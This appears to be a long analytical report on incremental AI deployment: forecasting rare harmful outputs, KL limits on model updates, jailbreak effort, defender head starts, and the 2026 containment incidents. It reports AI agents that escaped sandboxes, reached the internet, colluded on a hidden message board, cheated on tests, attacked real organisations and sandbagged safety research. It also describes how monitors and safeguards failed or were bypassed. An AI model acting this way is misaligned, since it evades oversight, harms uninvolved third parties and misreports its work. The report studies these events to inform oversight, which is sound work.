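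1. Estimate p for each request in the test, either by repeating the request many times or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular answer.
2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ, and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = a · ψ + b. The slope, a, is negative, because fewer requests reach higher scores.
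4. Extend the line. Among n requests, the worst should score about as high as the top 1/n of all requests, so set S to 1/n. This gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Turn the score back into a probability: p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

(The paper prints the formula in step 4 with a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from the line above it.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods and heat waves. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which makes the line approximately straight.

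The formula implies a simple pattern. Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the logarithm of p moves toward zero by the same proportion. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% have a p of at least one in a million, and the very worst has a p of one in 10,000. The power of ten has gone from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase:

| Number of requests | Power of ten | Forecast p for the worst request |
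|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2 | 6.5% |

Someone who sent each of the 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. Yet the forecast is that a deployment of a million requests will include one that elicits the dangerous behavior about once in 15 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these requests and checked them against samples of up to 90,000. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

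The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one power of ten, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. They were still better than forecasts from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new one. Underestimating is the worse mistake here because it could lead a developer to widen access too soon.

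Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but only roughly indicates whether an answer would help anyone. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers repeated each request at least 100 times and checked whether the replies contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would work more than half the time.

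They also tested for misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions like those a business might give a model, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions about topics such as avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest chance of a misaligned answer was off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made a misaligned answer more likely than not.

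Forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues considered a team that could use a cheap model to write many attacks or an expensive one to write fewer, better attacks. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. It was right 79% of the time when the options differed by a factor of more than 100. The gain is modest but useful, since a mistake matters little when the options are nearly equal.

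The method applies only to larger numbers of the same kind of request. In the experiments, the larger set was at most about a thousand times the size of the test set, while widely used models get billions of requests a day. The researchers think the trend would hold at that scale, but they haven't checked. They also assumed that nobody learns from failed attempts, which real attackers do.

Because of these limits, the method works better for a staged release than for a new model. When a developer opens the same model to a larger group of similar users, the earlier group's requests are a good sample of what the larger group will send, and the developer can update the forecast as new requests come in. A new model can change every elicitation probability, so the developer has to start again. But the new test may need only 1,000 requests, which makes it practical to repeat at each step.

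Jones and colleagues compare forecasting with searching directly for the worst input. A direct search can turn up an input so strange that nobody would use it, or miss a common danger by searching the wrong kinds of input. A forecast avoids some of these mistakes, but it gives only a probability, so the red team can't learn from it what the worst input will look like.

### Limiting how far each step can go

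If developers could guarantee that each new model behaves almost like the last, red teams would have much less to search. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued for small steps in a comment on *AGI Ruin*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Schulman wrote that it is much safer to deploy AI in steps, raising the stakes, the length of tasks and the AI's autonomy a little at a time. Each model would face only slightly unfamiliar situations, and people could use it to help supervise the next.

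A commenter called Vaniver answered that some capabilities are smooth and others are lumpy. Memorising a multiplication table is smooth, because a model can always learn a few more entries, while understanding how multiplication works is lumpy. Vaniver guessed that a network learning to multiply would at some point jump from multiplying only the pairs it had memorised to multiplying nearly all pairs. A model that had only memorised a small table would also be little help in checking one that could multiply anything.

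Schulman agreed that capabilities sometimes appear abruptly, but still thought small steps much safer than using a model for something unprecedented where a lot is at stake. One of his suggestions was to limit the KL divergence between each new model and a model known to be safe. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If new(y) and old(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to an output y, then:

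KL = Σ new(y) · ln[ new(y) / old(y) ]

The sum runs over all possible outputs and is 0 if the models are identical. Suppose the old model begins half its replies with "Sure" and half with "Yes", while the new one begins 60% with "Sure" and 40% with "Yes". The KL divergence is then 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02.

Vaniver's reply was that such a limit works against chance but not against an optimiser. A dangerous change can be confined to a small part of a model's behaviour, where it hardly affects the total. Take a new model that behaves exactly like the old one except in one situation out of 100,000. In that situation, it always takes a dangerous action that the old model would have taken once in a billion times. Averaged over all situations, the KL divergence is:

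0.00001 · ln(1,000,000,000) ≈ 0.0002

That is about a hundredth of what it took to change "Yes" to "Sure". If training altered the model at random, the permitted change would be spread over thousands of harmless choices like that one, and very little of it would affect the dangerous action. But anything that benefits from the dangerous action can concentrate all of the permitted change on that action.

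The optimiser can be a training process as well as a person. Ordinary training also searches for whatever earns a reward. For example, Cursor's coding model learned to make invalid tool calls because its failures then didn't count.

Small steps can also add up. Suppose the old model takes a dangerous action in one reply out of a million, and the limit is 0.02 per step. The first step could raise the rate to about one in 350. If the developer sees nothing wrong and uses the new model as the next safe reference, the second step could raise it to about one in 50 and the third to one in 20. Measuring every model against the original would prevent this, but it would also limit how much the models could improve.

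A KL limit rules out some bad outcomes, since a model under it can't suddenly start behaving dangerously everywhere. In terms of the toy model, though, it limits the average amount of change, and the red team still has to find where the change is. Vaniver accepted that small steps would be safer than large ones, and mainly doubted that developers would be able to take them.

Yudkowsky objected by asking what anyone could achieve with such careful steps in the six months before a less careful developer built something deadly. Schulman answered that they could do safety research and set up regulators and monitoring. How much that helps depends on the careful developer's lead, which has little to do with how hard it is to search for dangerous capabilities.

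They also disagreed about whether models can help people check other models. Schulman argued that it is easier to check a proof than to write one, and that people could improve their judgement by dividing up the work and having models point out flaws. Vaniver explained the opposing worry that if a check has any gap, a powerful system can search through a huge number of candidates until it finds one that passes because of the gap.

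Cheating by models is a practical problem for automated red teams, which depend on software to judge whether an attack or a task succeeded. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cybersecurity capabilities. A model that passes a hacking test by finding the answer somewhere has shown a different ability from the one the test was meant to measure, and somebody has to read the record of the run to notice.

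### How much work it takes to defeat safeguards

The best measurements of how search effort changes between model generations come from attacks on safeguards. AISI's experts tried to get two leading models, released six months apart, to answer forbidden questions about biological weapons. They needed 10 minutes for the first model, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours for the second, which required a new jailbreak.

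This roughly fortyfold increase is progress, but it comes from a single pair of models in one of the best-defended areas. AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. Simple, widely known attacks still worked on some very recent models, and models were often much easier to jailbreak for requests outside biology. AISI found that general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. It attributes most of the differences to how much work the developers put into safeguards, so a later model isn't necessarily harder to attack.

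In 2026, AISI's red team got OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model to give hacking advice after about six hours, close to the earlier seven hours for biology, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The two figures suggest that a determined expert could still get through in about a working day. They don't show that progress had stopped, because they concern different subjects and perhaps different developers.

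Hours of expert time are also becoming a less useful measure of how difficult the search is. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a program can do the searching, the difficulty depends more on computing power and on whether the developer notices thousands of suspicious requests.

Public contests can test each model with far more attacks than a small team could make by hand. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, an average of about 82,000 per model, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. The numbers appear to come from a contest that AISI ran with the company Gray Swan AI. About one attempt in 29 succeeded, and no model withstood every attempt. But contestants copy what works, so the 62,000 successes may reflect far fewer distinct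 weaknesses.

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That is about the same as running 1,000 GPUs for a month. OpenAI said it had never tested safeguards so intensively before a release, and it planned to continue the search while the model was in use. An outside group without that budget would find it very hard to repeat a search of this size for every new model.

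Better resistance to attacks helps most against people who give up quickly. In OpenAI's tests of instructions hidden in outside material, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of withstanding 100 of them would rise from 2% to 81%, but the chance of withstanding 1,000 would still be 12% at the higher rate. For its hardest jailbreak tests, OpenAI therefore reports how often a model resists every one of a given number of attempts.

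Comparisons between generations can also overstate the newer model's improvement. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI explains in the Astra system card that it built the fixed set of jailbreaks to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly.

This effect can be large. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each fails against a different random 10% of attacks. If a tester keeps only the attacks that beat the old model, the old model will refuse 0% of them and the new one 90%, although neither is safer. OpenAI took half of its fixed set from an attacker that had not supplied any of Astra's training data. This shows whether Astra learned more than the attacks it trained on, but it doesn't remove the advantage that selecting attacks this way gives it over older models.

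OpenAI's other jailbreak tests are fairer because the attacker converses with each model and adapts to its answers. Astra did better than earlier models on these tests too, so at least some of the improvement is real. However, testers have to search each model afresh, which reusing old attacks was supposed to avoid.

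## Dangers that appear before release, in training and internal use

The first risky step in incremental deployment comes before any customer has access, while red teams are still examining the model inside the company. This stage was often unsafe in 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during training and testing. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind the largest of these attacks.

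### OpenAI's three stages

The stages that OpenAI set out in November 2026 differ in what a model can access and in what keeps it from doing harm. During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes without live internet access. OpenAI can't yet count on the model's alignment, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* notes that risk rises in internal deployment because employees can connect the model to more of the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal systems. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, real-time monitoring and controls in the software around the model. Alignment and these controls become even more important in external deployment, where access widens further.

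Before an OpenAI model advances, a safety review must find that its combined protections are sufficient for its capabilities and the access it will have. This finding is a judgement rather than a pass mark on a test. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards.

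OpenAI used to require fewer safeguards during development. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before release for models with High capability, but during development only for models with Critical capability. A model that was very good at hacking could therefore be trained and tested without the safeguards required for its release.

### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning. Many agents worked at the same time, mostly in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. On May 12, an agent left a note for the others on an internal service that the sandboxes shared, asking for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent used the same service to reach the internet.

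OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating and unauthorised messages became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training reinforced the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to try similar methods later.

The agents' activity crashed the shared service on July 4. Security staff fixed one weakness and rebuilt the service, incidentally erasing the messages, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. By July 8, the agents had set up a new message board and found another way onto the internet. They searched for answers to the test and, over the following days, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR (2026) and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, investigated independently and counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined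 the attack.

The attack depended on agents dividing up the work and sharing what they found, which let them do much more together than any could alone. Testing a single agent would have missed this. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but the others carried on.

The test itself contributed to the problem. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up. Most already had the answer they needed, but believed that OpenAI's grader would also check how they had obtained it. It didn't, so their continued attacks on a real company did not improve their scores.

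In this case, testing was more dangerous than ordinary use would have been, because OpenAI had left out many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It later found that running the main model with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also wasn't monitoring the models' reasoning during the evaluation. It estimates that the monitors it had by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

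An internal team had noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but the leaders who handled the crash in July didn't know how significant these warnings were. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20. Its later review found many other cases, and by October it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

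### The September training run

OpenAI announced stronger containment and monitoring in August. On September 20, another agent escaped containment, this time during training on an ordinary search task. The agent had to work out from a few clues who had written a blog post. It guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, the benchmark that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised, and looked for the answer in a stored copy of the web. When that failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Fourteen of the questions included clues from the task, and four asked for ways to reach more of the internet.

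The direct harm seems to have been slight, but the incident undermined OpenAI's safety case. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the case assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. An alert did reach a human reviewer, but the run failed to stop automatically, and staff took about two and a half hours to stop it by hand. OpenAI's rule for the most serious alerts allowed 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

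Better rewards alone would not have prevented this, because training already penalised the behaviour correctly. OpenAI decided not to train that model further. It also halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and resumed on October 1, 11 days after the incident.

During the halt, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that no route to the internet was trivial to exploit while hiding from the monitors. This is a weaker claim than saying the models can't get out, and it means safety also depends on how fast people respond. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

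### Anthropic's four cases

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. These runs made up three incidents, and Anthropic found a fourth in August. All four happened in exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the testing company Irregular, which built the exercises, had left the internet connected after a misunderstanding.

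- **Claude Opus 4.7** couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but in two it decided that the company must be part of the exercise. It never stopped of its own accord.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package in a public software library, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. It had reasoned that this was "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the date was in 2026.
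- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 real targets. It was the only one of the first three that stopped itself, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test*.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally broke its target, which made the task impossible. It tried to quit eight times, but the exercise gave it no way to do so, and it went on to attack a stranger's machine. It considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated party in only 1% of its blocks of reasoning.

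SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that Anthropic attributes the models' behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic was less worried about the Opus 4.6 case because of the attempts to quit.

These models did real damage partly because they mistook a real situation for a test. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is the reverse, that a model will behave well because it detects a test. Telling a model that nothing is real gives it a reason to dismiss evidence to the contrary, which is dangerous if the developer is mistaken. More realistic tests could make this worse by making fake companies harder to tell apart from real ones.

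Anthropic's record in these tests looked clean until July because nobody had checked closely enough. The Opus 4.6 attack in January went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports no further cases of similar severity.

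In a separate test, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%) and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate is far higher than the one in 23,500 for Anthropic's runs, but the tasks and models were different, and many of Anthropic's runs may never have accessed the internet. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

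### How a delayed release can produce a larger jump

If a developer delays a release but keeps improving its models internally, the public eventually gets several steps' worth of progress at once. Customers, outside researchers and the people who defend computer networks don't see the small steps that the developer saw along the way.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, which gives a rough idea of the size of these jumps. The table shows how much longer the tasks would become between public releases at that rate and at twice that rate.

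| Time between public releases | At AISI's rate | At twice the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| 12 months | 5.9 times | 34 times |

The faster column is hypothetical, but METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The table also assumes that the developer doesn't slow down. If it stops training as well as delaying the release, the gap doesn't grow in this way.

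There is little public evidence on how far internal models are ahead of released ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. This suggests that Anthropic had the model about four months before the general public, though selected outside partners had a version sooner. This is a single case, and the gap probably varies a good deal between companies and over time.

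Developers can take even longer to disclose internal problems. OpenAI disclosed its long-running model's unauthorised GitHub submission at least 10 weeks after it happened. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company published details of six more incidents in September 2026, including one from October 2025. Other developers working on similar models therefore had little chance to learn from these failures in the meantime.

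### Unreleased models that help build their successors

A model can have a large effect without being released, because staff use it to build the next one. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's internal code as of June 2026. At OpenAI, the share of computing power used to write internal AI code rose a hundredfold in six months.

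These figures don't measure how much of the research AI does. A model may write most of the code while people still choose the experiments and interpret the results, and a hundredfold increase can start from a very small base. But METR's researchers believe help from AI explains much of the acceleration at Anthropic, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If they are right, delaying a release does little to slow the growth of dangerous capabilities while staff keep using the model.

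A fault in an internal model could also affect its successors. Transformer describes how a model might alter a few numbers, hide an inconvenient result or lead researchers to pursue an idea that won't work. These actions are hard to notice in research because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Astra's covert underperformance on safety research is a mild example, and OpenAI discovered it only because its researchers noticed something odd while using the model.

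Evaluators often use versions of a model that lack the usual safeguards. An employee could misuse these versions, or an intruder could steal them. Far fewer people have access to them than to a public release, but each person can do much more with the model.

### The pauses of 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computation it covers. The September halt was OpenAI's second in less than three months. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) took this as a sign that the August measures had been insufficient.

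Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On November 30, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if safety work fell short.

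Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He could be right that it is a substantial setback for Anthropic, but dangerous capabilities might still arrive almost as soon as before, because the delay applies only to Anthropic's next model.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety, alignment and security work can start at once. The delay adds a small step within internal deployment and gives staff time to look for faults before the model can influence its successors. It probably slows research only a little, since staff can still use the previous model. But two weeks is short compared with the seven months that the Opus 4.6 attack went unnoticed.

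Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original training date or the new one, and that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because the company had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in an October stock market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

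### The case for outside oversight

The people these incidents harmed were not customers and had not agreed to take part in a test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the Hugging Face attack to a new aircraft falling on bystanders during a test flight. Developers bear only part of such harm, which is a good reason not to let them decide on their own how much risk to take.

Current American law requires little of AI developers. Transformer reported in the summer of 2026 that California's SB 53, then the only state law of its kind in force, required large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state regular reports. The law set no minimum standard for their safety practices, and the reports were private. Legal researcher Mackenzie Arnold thought the Hugging Face attack would probably not have counted as a reportable incident.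 Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but auditors will check only whether a company follows its own plan, not whether the plan is adequate.

OpenAI voluntarily withdrew its long-running model from staff, although no law required it to and doing so slowed its own research. But outside scrutiny has found problems that the companies missed. Anthropic came across the Opus 4.6 attack while collecting transcripts to share with METR. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood discovered a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

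Amodei has called for mandatory testing and for independent evaluators who work inside AI companies and have access similar to an employee's. They could confirm that a training run had stopped, or that nobody was using a new model for the wrong kind of research. METR's investigation of Anthropic's four cases is a limited version of this. Anthropic gave METR wide access to transcripts and let employees share confidential information with it, initially for eight weeks, extendable only if both agreed.

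## Who gets access first: defenders, the public and attackers

Most models eventually reach people outside the company that built them, and the developer can stage the release so that some people get access before others. If a model is good at finding security holes in software, the developer can give it first to the people who maintain important software, so that they can find and fix the holes. By the time attackers get the model, most of the holes it could help them find should be fixed.

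Giving defenders access first works only if they find the flaws that attackers would find and their repairs spread faster than access to the model does. It also fails if a comparable model appears elsewhere first, because attackers will use that one instead. It works much better against hacking than against biological attacks, because people can't be made resistant to a disease in a few weeks.

### A timeline for the head start

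Suppose that vetted defenders get a model in week 0 and the public gets it in week h. Repairing a flaw takes r weeks, counted from its discovery until users have the fix. In week c, another developer releases a comparable model that anyone can use. Attackers gain the ability in week h or week c, whichever comes first, so defenders who find a flaw in week t repair it in time if:

t + r ≤ min(h, c)

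This leaves them min(h, c) − r weeks of useful searching. Anything they find later will still be open when attackers start looking. If a thorough search takes s weeks at a steady pace, the share of flaws that defenders repair in time is:

[min(h, c) − r] / s

The share can't go below zero or above 100%. The table assumes a search of 12 weeks.

| Head start (h) | Repair time (r) | Rival model (c) | Useful searching | Share repaired in time |
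|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 weeks | 2 weeks | Week 13 | 7 weeks | 58% |
| 9 weeks | 6 weeks | Week 13 | 3 weeks | 25% |
| 9 weeks | 13 weeks | Week 13 | None | None |
| 26 weeks | 2 weeks | Week 13 | 11 weeks | 92% |
| 26 weeks | 6 weeks | Week 13 | 7 weeks | 58% |
| 26 weeks | 2 weeks | Week 6 | 4 weeks | 33% |

If a rival appears in week 13, a 26-week head start is worth no more than a 13-week one. Faster repairs still help even when the developer can't control its rivals.

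The formula is rather favorable to defenders. It assumes that they find everything attackers would find and that r is fixed, although maintainers who receive a thousand reports at once will need longer for each.

### Nine weeks with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing. The first group included Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. On June 2, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations would join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The public got Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with strong safeguards against hacking, a week later, which gave the first partners a head start of nine weeks.

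Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

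These numbers don't show how much of the gain came from the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from working out how to use it in an attack, known as exploitation. On an index of about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

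The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, received five reports from Mythos Preview. Only one described a real vulnerability, and it was minor.

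If older models could already find most of the flaws, attackers could too, so defenders' head start was the time they had before attackers could easily turn those flaws into working attacks. Skill at exploitation also helps defenders directly, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves people from checking false alarms.

Repairs lagged behind reports. By May 22, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed 75. Anthropic put the average repair time at two weeks, but that average presumably excludes flaws that were still unfixed. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

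Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public record almost five months after the launch. Anthropic counted 26,153 findings, of which about 10% had reached its disclosure ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Claude had also overrated the findings' severity. Among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers classed only 51.3% that way.

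Even the higher figure is only about 20 repairs a week. Anthropic expected its scans up to May to yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software, which would take almost four years to fix at that pace. The pace may well improve, and some projects fix flaws without announcing the repairs. Companies that repair their own code are much faster. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic security product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

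Researchers customarily give a software maker up to 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A maintainer who got a report on the first day of Project Glasswing could have kept to that schedule and still not have fixed the flaw when Fable 5 came out.

Anthropic was therefore relying on Fable 5's safeguards to extend the head start. On May 22 it had written that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5, having doubled the number of staff working on safeguards.

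### The June restrictions

The safeguards soon led to a dispute. Researchers at Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models, found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version for Glasswing partners that has fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

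Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but many outsiders agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the restrictions that nearly 150 security leaders signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos distinguished between a demonstration that a flaw is exploitable and a complete attack. He said that only the Mythos models could turn one into the other without help, and that nobody could hand Fable the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's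 banned model* (2026) quotes him at length. (Stamos works for a company that sells AI security, so he isn't a disinterested party either.)

If Stamos and Anthropic are right, c was already zero for the ability that worried the government, because attackers could get it elsewhere on the day Fable 5 came out. In that case, withdrawing Fable 5 gave defenders no extra time. The withdrawal also took Mythos 5 away from the people who were using it to find flaws.

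The government had some reason to be cautious. A trick that gets a model to do one harmless thing may also get it to do a harmful one, and officials could hardly have known within three days what else this trick could make the model do. A short pause to find out would have been reasonable, but the controls lasted 18 days, which is hard to justify on the public evidence.

Approved US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 from June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new filter. Anthropic reports that the filter blocks Amazon's bypass technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic and several partners have since begun drafting a scale for rating bypasses. The first criterion is how much a bypass lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, and Amazon's technique would score very low on it.

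### GPT-5.6 and Astra

The preview of GPT-5.6 was much shorter. It began on June 26 with about 20 partners and ended with the public release on July 9. That 13-day head start was slightly shorter than Anthropic's average repair time, so it could have done little to get software fixed before the release.

It was more useful for testing. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI also wanted to learn whether its safeguards would interfere with legitimate work.

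GPT-5.6 also provides a rough value for c. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on the hacking test ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. It appeared 11 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and OpenAI released Sol to the public two weeks after that. This is only one benchmark, and Sol had its own safeguards. Still, although Anthropic was seven months ahead of the trend, a rival seems to have caught up much sooner than that.

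OpenAI instead released Astra widely in September but restricted its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. Other defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The public and the vetted users have the same model, but the vetted users get a head start on certain skills. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that the company considers risky.

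With this arrangement, the head start h lasts until somebody gets past the safeguards, not until a fixed date. AISI's experts took about six hours to do this with an earlier ChatGPT model. An attacker using OpenAI's servers also has to avoid the company's monitoring, so a successful bypass may not last long.

Safeguards also hinder defenders, whose requests often look like an attacker's. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had already faced high refusal rates from leading models when OpenAI offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of Sol in August. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt even work not directly related to security.

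A model's developer can use it to search for software flaws before anyone else can. In a pre-release test of exploitation, Astra found and used two unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI then began reporting them to the maintainers, before customers had access to Astra.

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, defenders and attackers were in a close race to repair or exploit two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a server without logging in.

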